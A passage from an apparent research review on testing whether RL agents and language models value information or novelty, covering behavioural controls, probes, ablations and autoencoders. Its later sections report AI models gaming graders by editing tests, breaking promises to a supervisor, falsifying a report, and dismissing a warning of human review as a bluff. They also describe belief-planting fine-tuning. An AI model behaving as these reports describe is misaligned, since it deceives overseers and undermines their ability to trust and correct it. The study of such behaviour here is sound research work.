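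Poor planning explains some of the behaviour. In a purely numerical version, the models chose the better action in only 58.5% to 69.0% of cases when they had to work out the expected scores from the accuracies and costs. When You and colleagues supplied the scores, this rose to 83.4% to 99.7%. However, in the question-answering task, the first increase in cost still made all seven models consult the expert more often, even when the prompt gave the expected score for doing so. The expert's answer also replaced the model's own, so consulting the expert gave the models an answer rather than knowledge. These results don't support a stable $\beta$.

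*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gives clearer evidence of habit. It studied agents that look up evidence to answer questions, but gave them a source that returned nothing useful. When asked, the models correctly called the results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B stopped searching and answered on only 1 of 292 questions. An agent that valued information should have stopped querying a source it had judged useless.

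Training can teach an agent when to stop gathering information. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) includes a task where an agent pays to inspect options before choosing one. In one pair of runs, an untrained and a trained model both found the same best option early, worth 93.29. The untrained model inspected all 14 options, paid 134 in total and ended with −40.71. The trained model stopped after eight, paid 27 and ended with 66.29. The untrained model said it continued to make sure it wasn't missing something better. If that was its reason, its inspections were a misjudged means to a better result. A single pair of runs is too little to establish that training caused the difference.

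Models also differ a lot in how much information they buy. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), GPT-4o Mini uncovered many cells of a table at high cost before making a choice, GPT-3.5 Turbo uncovered few, and most other models behaved more like people. These choices affected the reward, so high spending could reflect either a taste for information or a poor estimate of its value. Separating these explanations requires a version where the information is useless, and a check that the model understands that it is useless.

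### Using noise and repetition

If a policy gives up reward for useless observations, the next step is to find out which property of them it responds to. Unpredictable noise can distinguish a policy that seeks prediction error from one that seeks information gain. Suppose a side room contains a coin with an unknown bias, and the policy can watch any number of tosses. All biases are equally plausible at first, and half of the tosses so far have come up heads.

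| Tosses seen | Squared prediction error on the next toss | Expected information about the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.28 bits |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.06 bits |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.007 bits |

As the tosses continue, the next one stays just as hard to predict, but there is less to learn from it. A policy attracted to prediction error should keep watching, while one that values information should leave for a room where it can still learn something, such as which of several levers opens a hatch. The policy needs enough memory to keep track of the tosses.

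The coin should always show the same two pictures. If every toss produced a new image, a policy that counts images would also stay, and the tester would mistake novelty-seeking for surprise-seeking. It also helps to run the test both with tosses that happen by themselves and with tosses that the policy causes. The curiosity module ignores only the first kind, so a policy that learned its preferences from this bonus may be attracted only to coins it tosses itself.

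Leaving the coin doesn't prove that a policy values information. A policy that seeks novelty could leave too, because a novelty bonus based on visit counts shrinks with repeated visits. To separate the two motives, the tester can let the policy choose between a new room whose contents it can fully predict and a familiar room with a lever it hasn't tried.

Repetition directly tests whether a policy seeks novelty. If it does, it should return to each room less often as it repeatedly passes through the same rooms in one episode. But its visits might also decline because the episode is nearly over, or because the policy drifts into a loop. The tester should therefore replace one familiar room with a new one partway through, at a different time in each episode. A policy that seeks novelty should go to the new room whenever it appears, while one that has merely become inactive should not.

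A policy that keeps returning to the same options may still be interested in new ones, because repeating a noisy measurement gives a more accurate value. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) found that three of five language models used too many of their measurements on candidates they had already tested, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. The paper's explanation is that the three ran out of new candidates worth testing. When given a list of ten untested ones, they repeated themselves less and found better candidates. A test of preference for novelty should therefore give the policy the new options, so that the result doesn't depend on its ability to think of them.

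### Controls and sample size

A policy may press a button for reasons unrelated to information. The most important control is an identical button, with the same penalty for pressing it, that lights up a random door and so reveals nothing. If the policy presses this button 5% of the time and the informative one 10% of the time, only the difference of 5 percentage points can count as evidence that it values information. The tester should also swap the buttons' positions and colours between episodes, and run the whole test on one policy trained without any bonus and another trained with a known bonus weight. With a language model, the tester can also change what the model believes about its grader.

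A difference between 5% and 10% takes more episodes to detect than one might expect. To have an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.95\,]}{(0.10 - 0.05)^2} \approx 430$$

episodes with each button. With 50 episodes each, the expected result is about five presses against two or three, which could easily be chance.

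The 430 episodes have to be independent. If the policy always takes its most probable action and the maze never changes, all 430 episodes will be identical, so the tester needs different mazes. Choices within one episode tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of choices from separate episodes. If each episode contains ten choices with a correlation of 0.2 between them, the tester needs about 2.8 times as many choices, or 1,210 in 121 episodes.

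All of these episodes come from a single trained network. A network trained the same way from different random starting weights may behave differently, so a claim about a training method needs many networks. If five out of five networks give up reward for useless information, the true share that would do so could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. A tester needs about 20 networks per method to distinguish a method that produces this preference in 80% of networks from one that produces it in 40%.

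That can take a lot of computing time. Langosco and colleagues, who report that their results held across several random seeds, needed about 30 hours on one graphics processor for each training run. Forty such runs would take about 1,200 hours. Testers without that much computing time can still do the two-door test properly on one policy, as long as they claim only that this particular network gives up reward for useless information.

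## Looking for motives inside the network

A policy that keeps giving up points for useless information may value the information, or it may be acting on a habit or a misunderstanding that the tester missed. A tester with access to the weights can also examine the network's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute as they turn an observation into an action. If novelty affects the policy's choices, those numbers should include some measure of it.

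The tester first tries to read novelty, uncertainty or control from the activations, then removes or alters that quantity inside the network and checks whether the policy's choices change. Finally, the tester repeats the change in a situation where the quantity has no instrumental value. This last step matters most, because a policy that explores only to find treasure also has to keep track of where it has been, so it could give the same results in the first two steps.

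| Can the tester read it? | Does removing it change choices when it is useful? | Does removing it change choices when it is useless? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | The network lacks it, or encodes it in a form the tester missed |
| Yes | No | No | The policy doesn't use it, or the network holds a second copy |
| Yes | Yes | No | The policy uses it as a means |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The policy may value it in itself, if it can tell that it is useless |

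A habit could also produce the pattern in the last row, so the controls for behavioural tests still apply.

### Reading a quantity from the activations

The simplest tool is a *linear probe*. The tester records the activations $h$ of one layer in many situations, calculates the true value of the quantity in each, and fits

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

where $w$ contains one weight for each activation. If the probe predicts the quantity well in mazes left out of the fitting, the layer contains that information in a form that later layers could easily use. A more complex probe might compute the quantity itself from other information in the layer, so its success would reveal less about the policy.

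Even a linear probe can succeed for the wrong reason. The number of rooms a policy has entered grows during an episode, so a probe for that number would do fairly well on a network that only tracks time. A better test compares the same time step in different episodes and checks whether the probe can predict if the room behind a particular door is new. A policy without memory is a useful baseline. If a probe still predicts visit counts from that policy's activations in a maze that doesn't show where the agent has been, it must be using something other than a record of visits, such as the distance from the start.

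Probe results can also depend on when the activations are recorded. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes on a language model that moved around a grid, and recovered its position, the goal's location and several planned moves. The activations preserved broader spatial information and longer plans before the model reasoned about its move, and became more specific to the next action afterwards. A tester who probes only after the reasoning could miss a measure of novelty that was there earlier.

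Attention maps are easier to make but less informative. Grad-CAM, a common method, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) compared five agents on *CoinRun* and concluded that curiosity broadens attention. The highlighted area covered 37.6% of the image for the agent with the curiosity module and 28.1% for DQN, which was trained on task reward alone. But PPO, also trained on task reward alone, reached 31.5%, which is 3.4 points above DQN and only 1.5 points below the agent with a random network distillation bonus (33.0%). The learning algorithm may therefore explain much of the difference between DQN and the curiosity agent. Pandev used ten levels of one game and gives no margins of error for these figures. Even a reliable difference would be weak evidence about motives,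 since attending to more of the image can also help a policy find coins.

### The value estimate for novelty

Some networks already have an output that estimates future novelty, and it is tempting to treat this as a direct reading of the motive. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, trained their agent with two value estimates:

$$V(s) = V_E(s) + V_I(s)$$

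$V_E$ estimates the future game score and $V_I$ the future bonus. Burda and colleagues separated them mainly to treat the end of a game differently. The future score stops counting at "game over", since otherwise an agent could collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and repeat. The future bonus continues into the next game, so that the agent isn't too cautious to attempt a dangerous jump towards a secret room. They also expected separate estimates to help when both returns stopped at the end of the game, because the bonus changes during training while the scoring does not, but they found no benefit over a single estimate in that case.

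The training algorithm uses the two estimates only to calculate how much better a step turned out than expected, a difference called the *advantage*. They don't choose the agent's actions. *TABX* (2026), which uses the same kind of bonus in a simulated battle game, computes an advantage for each reward and adds the two. Suppose that entering a side room has an advantage of −1 for the score and +2 for the bonus. The total is +1, so training makes the policy more likely to enter. Once the weights are frozen, the tester could delete $V_I$ and the policy would enter the room as often as before.

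A high $V_I$ therefore doesn't show that the policy is attracted to a state, or even that much novelty was left. Burda and colleagues divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much the intrinsic returns varied, which can scale the bonus back up as it shrinks. $V_I$ can also be high just before the agent dies, because it includes novelty expected in the next game.

The estimate is still useful for planning other tests. It shows where the bonus was expected during training, so a tester can look for rooms with a high $V_I$ and a low $V_E$ and check whether the frozen policy goes there. Probe results need caution if $V_I$ and the policy share layers. Those layers have to contain whatever $V_I$ needs, so a probe for novelty may succeed there even if the policy doesn't use it.

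In Q-learning, by contrast, the agent chooses actions by comparing their estimated values. *When should agents explore?* (2021) describes a Q-learning network with a second output that estimates the value of each action for the intrinsic reward. When an agent acts on this kind of output, the estimate of future novelty directly controls its behaviour. The code that selects actions shows which case applies.

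### Changing the goal of a maze network

To find out whether a policy uses a quantity, the tester has to intervene on the network. *Ablation* removes part of the network's computation, for example by setting an activation to zero. The network may rarely produce a zero there, so it is often safer to substitute activations from another situation.

The clearest results of this kind in game-playing networks concern the location of a goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always within a 5 by 5 area in the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the policy sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Across about 5,000 mazes in which the policy had to choose between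 the two, three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the length of the path, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby triggers the policy to pursue it.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. The researchers looked at plots and found 11 channels that marked where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations of these channels with those from another maze. The policy's most probable action at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly through the location of the cheese, though the 11% suggests that they also carry other information.

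The researchers could also redirect the policy by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, which often sent it towards the corresponding part of the maze, but their control was only partial. In small mazes without cheese, the average probability of each step on the direct route to the chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per step, the policy would follow a ten-step route exactly about 1.3% of the time, although it could still reach the square by a less direct route. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

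In another experiment, Mini and colleagues calculated the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference made the policy much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They also calculated a similar difference for the top-right corner. Adding that one attracted the policy to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. A tester who only added or only subtracted a difference could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it.

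*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to intervene in a network that plays *Sokoban*. For each square of the board, the probes read 32 activations to predict how the agent and the boxes would later move. The researchers added the probes' weight vectors to the activations. In levels where the agent normally took a short route, the added vectors made it take a longer one. As a control, the researchers added vectors from random probes, scaled to a similar size. A tester who alters a network's internal measure of novelty needs the same control, because any large enough disturbance can change what a policy does.

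These experiments show where a policy is heading and how the network represents the destination, but not why the policy goes there. In the mazes, reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the episode, so the cheese channels could look the same whether the policy valued the cheese or the points. To study novelty, the tester would look for activations that mark unvisited rooms, then edit them to mark a familiar room instead. If the policy goes to the familiar room, it uses the mark. If it still goes there when unvisited rooms can't lead to any reward, it uses the mark for more than finding reward.

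### Exploration without a measure of novelty

An agent can explore systematically without a separate measure of novelty. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied an algorithm that gives the agent one target state $g$ and no reward at all. The agent learns a list of numbers $\psi(s)$ to represent each state, and chooses actions that it predicts will lead to states whose representations resemble that of the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that, if training fits the representations well enough, the agent acts as if it were maximising the implicit reward

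$$r(s) = \psi(s) \cdot \psi(g)$$

At first the agent has not learned to tell states apart, so nearly every state resembles the goal. When it visits a region and doesn't find the goal, training reduces that region's resemblance to the goal, which makes other regions more attractive. Once the agent reaches the goal, the resemblance rises along the successful path, and the agent repeats that path. A simplified version that stores the representations in a table instead of a neural network explored in the same way.

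Until the agent finds the goal, its implicit reward falls with repeated visits, much like a count bonus. A probe for novelty would probably succeed, and a tester could easily mistake the result for a preference for novelty. The difference appears after the agent finds the goal, when familiar states on the path become the most attractive. The theory also predicts that the agent will be drawn to places whose representations resemble the goal's, even if they are far from it, and the researchers' experiments support this.

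Only weight updates change the resemblance. In a frozen copy, interest in a place would therefore no longer fall after a search, and this source of exploration would disappear.

### A language model playing *Little Alchemy 2*

Pan and colleagues looked for uncertainty and empowerment inside a language model playing *Little Alchemy 2*, the element-combining game that Brändle and colleagues had used with human players. They released the study in January 2025 and revised it in May. Most of the models are from 2024, so the results describe an older generation. Each model had 500 attempts per game. Its prompt contained the rules, the elements it had so far and the results of its earlier attempts.

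| Player | Average number of elements found |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Humans | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (added in the revision) | 85 |
| o1 | 177 |

The weight on empowerment was close to zero for most of the models in a regression like the one for human players, but for o1 it was higher than for humans. Raising the temperature increased the weight on uncertainty but not the weight on empowerment. This fits Amayuelas and colleagues' argument that language agents explore through randomness rather than curiosity.

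A model might ignore empowerment because it doesn't represent it, or it might represent it without using it. To find out, Pan and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders* on Llama 3.1 70B. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a layer's activations $x$ into a list of features $z$ and then reconstructs the activations from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

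ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error and penalises active features, so ideally only a few are active at once and each represents something recognisable. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to choose a quantity beforehand. Pan and colleagues trained an autoencoder for every layer and searched for the features that best matched uncertainty, empowerment and the model's choices.

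Uncertainty correlated at 0.73 with a feature in layer 2, and empowerment correlated at 0.55 with one in layer 72. A feature in layer 1 best predicted the model's choices.

The search covered about 655,000 features, 8,192 in each of the model's 80 layers, so some high correlations are likely to be chance. If the data amounted to 100 independent observations, the best of that many unrelated features would reach a correlation of about 0.45 by luck. With 1,000 observations, it would reach only about 0.15. The effective number of observations may be small, because the model found about 25 elements per game and the same elements appear in trial after trial. Each feature may also mix several things, because the penalty on active features was kept very weak to avoid spoiling the reconstruction.

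Ablation provides better evidence, because removing a feature that matches empowerment only by chance is unlikely to change how the model uses empowerment. The researchers set the best-matching features to zero and let the models play again.

| Model | Feature removed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Empowerment | The weight on empowerment fell further |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Uncertainty | Most moves were invalid, leaving too few for the regression |
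| Llama 3.1 8B | Empowerment | The weights hardly changed, and the model found slightly fewer elements |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Uncertainty | The weight on uncertainty fell sharply, and the model found far fewer elements |

Removing the empowerment feature from the larger model had a specific effect, which suggests that the model uses it. But the weight on empowerment was small, and the result did not hold in the smaller model. Strengthening the feature also did not help the larger model find more elements.

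Removing the uncertainty feature did so much damage to the larger model that the result is almost no evidence about motives. The model evidently can't play without the feature, perhaps because it uses it to follow the prompt or keep track of earlier attempts. To separate specific effects from general damage, a tester should also remove random features that are about as active. Running the model with the autoencoder in place and nothing removed is also worthwhile, because an imperfect reconstruction can change behaviour by itself.

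### Does the model decide too early?

Pan and colleagues conclude that language models "think too fast". They argue that the model chooses an element in its first layers, before later layers process empowerment.

The order of the layers is weak evidence for this. The prompt lists earlier attempts, and the model tends to choose elements it has rarely used, so information about past use will predict the choice even before the model has made it. The layer where a feature best predicts the choice may therefore not be the layer where the network makes the choice.

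Layer 72 is also early enough to affect the answer. The eight layers after it can still carry information about an element to the point in the text where the model writes its answer. The researchers' own ablation suggests that they do. Removing a feature at layer 72 lowered the weight on empowerment, which could not have happened if earlier layers had already fixed the choice.

In the smaller model, uncertainty was clearest at layer 7, the choice at layer 15 and empowerment at layer 22. Empowerment also came last in the larger model, but there the choice was clearest at the very beginning.

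A more direct test would use two prompts that lead the model to choose different elements. The tester copies the activations from one run into the other, one layer at a time, at the point just before the model answers. The earliest layer where copying switches the choice shows how early the network has computed it.

Pan and colleagues also point to o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they answer. This could help because the model processes each word it writes through all its layers, so information that appears in a late layer for one word can still influence the next. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was much longer and more varied than GPT-4o's, but these models differ in their training, so the comparison can't show that the extra reasoning caused the better results. Recognising a promising element wasn't always enough. In one attempt, DeepSeek-R1 considered combinations with "continent",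 which could have led to many more elements, but combined "city" and "water" instead.

### When more options are useless

Motives are hard to judge here mainly because the models were instructed to find new elements. As with the human players who were paid per element, empowerment is then a means to a higher total, and o1's high weight on it may only reflect good planning. The ablation doesn't solve this. If a feature represents how useful an element will be, removing it will reduce the weight on empowerment whether the model's goal is more options or only a higher total.

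The internal evidence also comes from a model that hardly used empowerment. The more interesting case is o1, but outside researchers can't repeat the analysis on it, or on some newer models, because the weights are not public. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tests exploration in several models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and finds that training for exploration helps agents complete tasks. Its tests measure behavior in three text environments, and better performance there could come from exploring as a means to complete the task.

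To separate the two motives, the tester has to make extra options worthless. For example, the prompt could say that the next attempt is the last one and that only its result counts. The model chooses between two combinations that are both certain to produce a new element, one that could have led to many others and one that could have led to none. A model motivated only by a high total has no reason to prefer the first, and the tester can measure any preference by making that combination worth fewer points. The test works best with an invented game whose rules are in the prompt, so that the model can't rely on associations with familiar elements.

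If the model still gives up points for the more promising element, the tester removes the empowerment feature and offers the same choice again. If this weakens the preference, and removing random features doesn't weaken it similarly, that would mean the feature contributes to a preference for options that no longer help increase the total. As in any test on a final step, the tester must also check that the model correctly tracked that no attempts remained.

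The two-door test allows the same comparison in a game-playing network. The tester first finds activations that represent uncertainty about which door hides the reward, and checks that changing them affects how often the policy gives up points to press the informative button when it can choose a door. The tester then assigns the door and repeats the change. If the change still affects how often the policy presses the button, the activations influence its behaviour even when knowing where the reward is can't improve its score. If the policy presses the informative button no more often than the uninformative one, there is no preference to explain by looking inside the network.

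## Testing language models trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike a small maze network, a language model learns about rewards and graders from text before its reinforcement learning begins, and much of that reinforcement learning consists of coding tasks that an automatic grader scores. Such a model might investigate a problem thoroughly because it expects a grader to score thoroughness highly. It can describe its motives, but the descriptions may be wrong. Because it can also detect a test, its behaviour may be a response to being tested.

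*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, measures the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its behaviour depend on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper calls this reward-seeking. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in an evaluation, or a monitor that watches a deployed model. An agent in a boat-racing game that circles forever to hit the same targets earns a lot of reward, but it is not reward-seeking in this sense because it has no concept of reward.

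### Why a statement in the prompt is not enough

The easiest test to run is to tell the model in the prompt that the grader prefers one coding style and the user another, then swap the two preferences and see whether the code changes. Højmark and colleagues tried this on two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), one from early and one from late in the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that is now several generations old. Both checkpoints shifted towards the grader's stated preference in every condition, so the test can detect reward-seeking.

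It could not show which checkpoint had more of it. When the preferences were in the user's message, the gap between grader and user grew from 56 percentage points in the early checkpoint to 69 in the late one, but the gap between grader and OpenAI's leadership fell from 50 to 48. When the preferences were in the system or developer message, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. Five other prompt-based tests also gave mixed results.

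One likely reason is that a prompt with an explicit conflict between two authorities looks like a test. The late checkpoint sometimes reasoned that the evaluator might want to see it resist the grader, and then resisted it. GPT-5.5, a newer model, was even more sensitive. With the conflict in the user's message, it favoured the grader over the two other authorities by 19 and 40 points. When an added one-line label made the task look like a hunt for a subtle bug, it favoured the other authorities over the grader by 9 and 5 points.

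### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs before the test, using synthetic document fine-tuning. This method trains a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers, all written as if some claim were true. Afterwards the model tends to repeat the claim when asked and to act on it, even though the prompt never mentions it.

Changing one belief at a time did not work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents in which EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model motivated to help the user might infer that the user likes whatever the grader likes. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer* and counter it by giving the two authorities opposite preferences.

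They fine-tune two copies of the same model. In the first copy's documents, the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$, such as double quotation marks, and another authority $D$ prefers the alternative, $\neg f$. The second copy's documents reverse both preferences. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of the first and second copies' programs that have feature $f$. The score is the difference between their log-odds:

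$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive score means that the model follows the grader's preference. The logarithm keeps a feature from seeming fixed just because it is very rare or very common. A rise in frequency from 1% to 5% adds 1.65 to the score, while a rise from 50% to 54% adds only 0.16.

The other authority was the worldwide community of users, OpenAI's leadership, or, as a control, a fictional EU law. The features were matters of taste in Python: building lists in one line or with loops, using single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half for each authority. The documents described only what the authorities preferred, not how an AI system responded, because a model could have imitated the response.

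### Models with a known target

To check the method, the researchers built three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. Each version was meant to please one authority, either the user, the grader or the leadership. For each version, they instructed the model to serve that authority and kept the runs in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning as though pleasing that authority were its own goal, and fine-tuned it on the result.

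On short Python problems, the method identified the right target for all three versions of the model. The grader-pleasing version showed a gap of 81 percentage points against the user in its choice between list constructions and loops. Across three further coding evaluations, the method still worked for the versions that served the grader and the leadership, but the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader on all three.

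Højmark and colleagues attribute this result to the version of the model rather than to the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the training to please users had been least effective on this version. The scores still moved towards the user compared with the original. This explanation is reasonable, but they reached it after seeing the result. The evidence therefore supports using the method to measure change between two versions of a model more than using it to judge a single version.

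### Fourteen coding evaluations

The main experiment followed o3 through a training run for capabilities, with no safety training. The researchers took four checkpoints and fine-tuned 36 copies of each, one for every combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations. Ten place the model in an ethical conflict, such as deciding whether to disable a monitor, but the score depended only on the style of the code.

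Averaged over all 14, the grader's advantage over each of the three other authorities grew between the first and last checkpoints, with a probability that rounds to 1.000. The scores for pairs without the grader changed much less, and the probability that they rose was 0.62 for user against leadership, 0.84 for leadership against EU law and 0.98 for user against EU law. Growing obedience to authorities in general would not produce this pattern.

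In 27 of the 42 combinations of an evaluation with a grader pairing, the probability that the grader's advantage had grown was above 0.95. On the ethical-dilemma task, the grader's advantage over the user more likely shrank than grew. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model *on a particular kind of task*, because a model might think about graders when it writes code and about the user's satisfaction when it chats. A score from coding tasks is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves in conversation.

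The rising score might also come from better recall of the documents. Late checkpoints mentioned the documents' content in their reasoning more often than early ones, and that content was nearly always the grader's preference. The grader's advantage still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pairing, when the analysis included only runs in which the model correctly recalled at least one authority's preference and got none wrong. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs on each of the ten added tasks, and it accepted runs in which the model recalled the grader's preference but not the other authority's.

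So the score may partly measure how readily a model recalls graders. A model that recalls only the grader's taste has not chosen it over the user's. Recalling the grader first may itself result from reinforcement learning, and it would count as reward-seeking under the study's definition, but it is a weaker finding than a willingness to overrule the user.

### Breaking a promise

Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one task, the model needs a restricted tool to finish its work, but to get access it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool, so it can succeed only by breaking its promise. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped what the grader rewards and what the leadership demands. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise, in about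 300 runs per condition.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Whether the late checkpoint was honest depended almost entirely on which authority wanted honesty. In one run it recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader only runs unit tests, and broke its promise. The researchers selected this example, so it shows that the model can disregard the leadership's view even after recalling it, but not how often it does. The two checkpoints differed in the same way on a second task, in which the model can falsify a regulatory report.

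Before any fine-tuning, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as the copy that had learned that its grader rewards completion, so nearly all of the difference between the copies comes from the other one becoming more honest. In the early checkpoint, both copies broke the promise much less often than the original model, even though one had learned that the grader rewards completion. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on thousands of documents about honesty and promises makes any model think more about honesty. The difference between the copies is still informative, but neither copy's rate is a good estimate of the original model's.

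### After training on exploits

A model that has learned to cheat its grader should score higher on this measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that it had trained on coding tasks where they could earn reward by editing the tests. They were versions of gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

When the models chose between list constructions and loops in short Python problems, their average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b adopted the cheating more strongly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than how to do that. The smaller figure for Kimi K2.5 is harder to interpret because all the documents were about OpenAI, which has no special role for a model from another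 company.

Most of the rates in the study come from a single fine-tuned copy. In an earlier trial with a smaller model, the researchers repeated one fine-tuning five times and the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%, so chance differences between copies are probably small compared with these shifts. But the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%. The growth during training was also observed in only one run of one model family.

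Future models may also realize that the planted information is false. Automated graders searched about 80,000 runs for signs that a model suspected this, and the researchers confirmed one case after checking the flagged runs by hand. The search could only detect suspicions that a model had written down.

### What a low score leaves open

A model can score low without being intrinsically motivated. It may be following the user or the developer, or it may not have recalled the documents during the task. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to affect behaviour at all, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just be due to a poor set-up.

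A score near zero can even hide strong reward-seeking. Suppose that the log-odds of exploring are

$$a + gG + uU$$

where $G$ is 1 if the model believes the grader wants exploration and −1 if it believes the grader doesn't, and $U$ is the same for the user. The weights $g$ and $u$ show how much the model cares about each, and $a$ is its tendency to explore regardless of both. With opposite preferences, the difference between the two copies is $2(g-u)$. It is zero whenever the model follows the grader and the user equally.

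Adding two more copies, in which the grader and user agree, would solve this problem, because the difference between those two copies is $2(g+u)$. The table shows how often three imaginary models with $a = 0$ would explore.

| Grader wants exploration | User wants exploration | Follows both ($g=u=1$) | Follows the grader only ($g=1$, $u=0$) | Follows neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 88% | 73% | 50% |
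| Yes | No | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| No | Yes | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| No | No | 12% | 27% | 50% |

The two middle rows are the original design, which cannot distinguish a model that follows both authorities from one that follows neither. Combined with the two-door test, the four copies could help a tester judge a language model that gives up points for useless information. If the model gives up points equally often across the four copies, its beliefs about the grader and the user probably don't explain the behaviour. The remaining possible explanations would include curiosity, habit, misunderstanding and the wishes of a third party such as the developer.

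The tester should interpret the overall rate cautiously, as in the honesty experiment, because thousands of documents about exploration could make every copy explore more or less than the original. The tester can use the copies to rule out reward-seeking, but should use the original to measure how much the model gives up to get information.

A high score also does not show whether a model treats a grader's approval as an end in itself or seeks it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding retraining, because Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both cases. In principle, the protected aim could be exploration.

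### When a model's reasoning mentions reward

A model's written reasoning may not show whether it is seeking reward. On tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints wrote about satisfying a grader in 30–32% of runs, but an automated judge found actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The judge was noisy, so the difference is only weak evidence that models act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's activations showed signs of grader awareness that neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned.

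Even explicit mentions of reward are ambiguous. Turner, who argued that reward shapes a policy without necessarily becoming its goal, gives four readings of a sentence such as "To get higher reward, I should do X". The right-hand column adds what each reading predicts the model would do if it had to choose between earning the reward and doing the task properly.

| Reading | Likely choice |
|---|---|
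| "Reward" is a loose word for doing well | Does the task properly |
| The model repeats how its training texts describe AI systems | Either, since the phrase may have no influence on the choice |
| Reward helps the model reach another goal | Takes the reward as long as it serves that goal |
| The model values reward in itself | Takes the reward even if it serves nothing else |

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* comes close to offering this choice. The model has to output a number, and a field in the prompt offers a reward for an odd number, which would violate the user's instructions. The late o3 checkpoint took the reward more often than the early checkpoint or the released version. It did not follow the hint when the field had a name like "cost" or "loss", so it was responding to the meaning of the word and not just to a conspicuous hint. It also worked out hints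 written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read.

The late checkpoint still took the reward in some runs after the prompt said explicitly that doing so would be misaligned. It also did so when the prompt warned that a person would review its reasoning, and in several of those runs it decided that the warning was a bluff. These results make it less likely that the model simply misunderstood the user by taking the reward field in such a trivial request as a hint about what they wanted.

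In the discussion of these results, one participant argues that the model wants reward for its own sake, because a model with a hidden long-term aim would not reveal its misbehaviour by exploiting the hint so openly. The reply is that the model may expect not to be caught, or expect that being caught will not lead to retraining that matters to it. The model's reasoning contains so many layers of guessing about what the testers want that it supports almost any interpretation.

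To separate the last two readings, a tester would have to make reward useless for every other goal the model might have, as the assigned door makes information useless for finding the prize. This is hard to do because nobody has a complete list of those goals.

### Asking models how motivated they are

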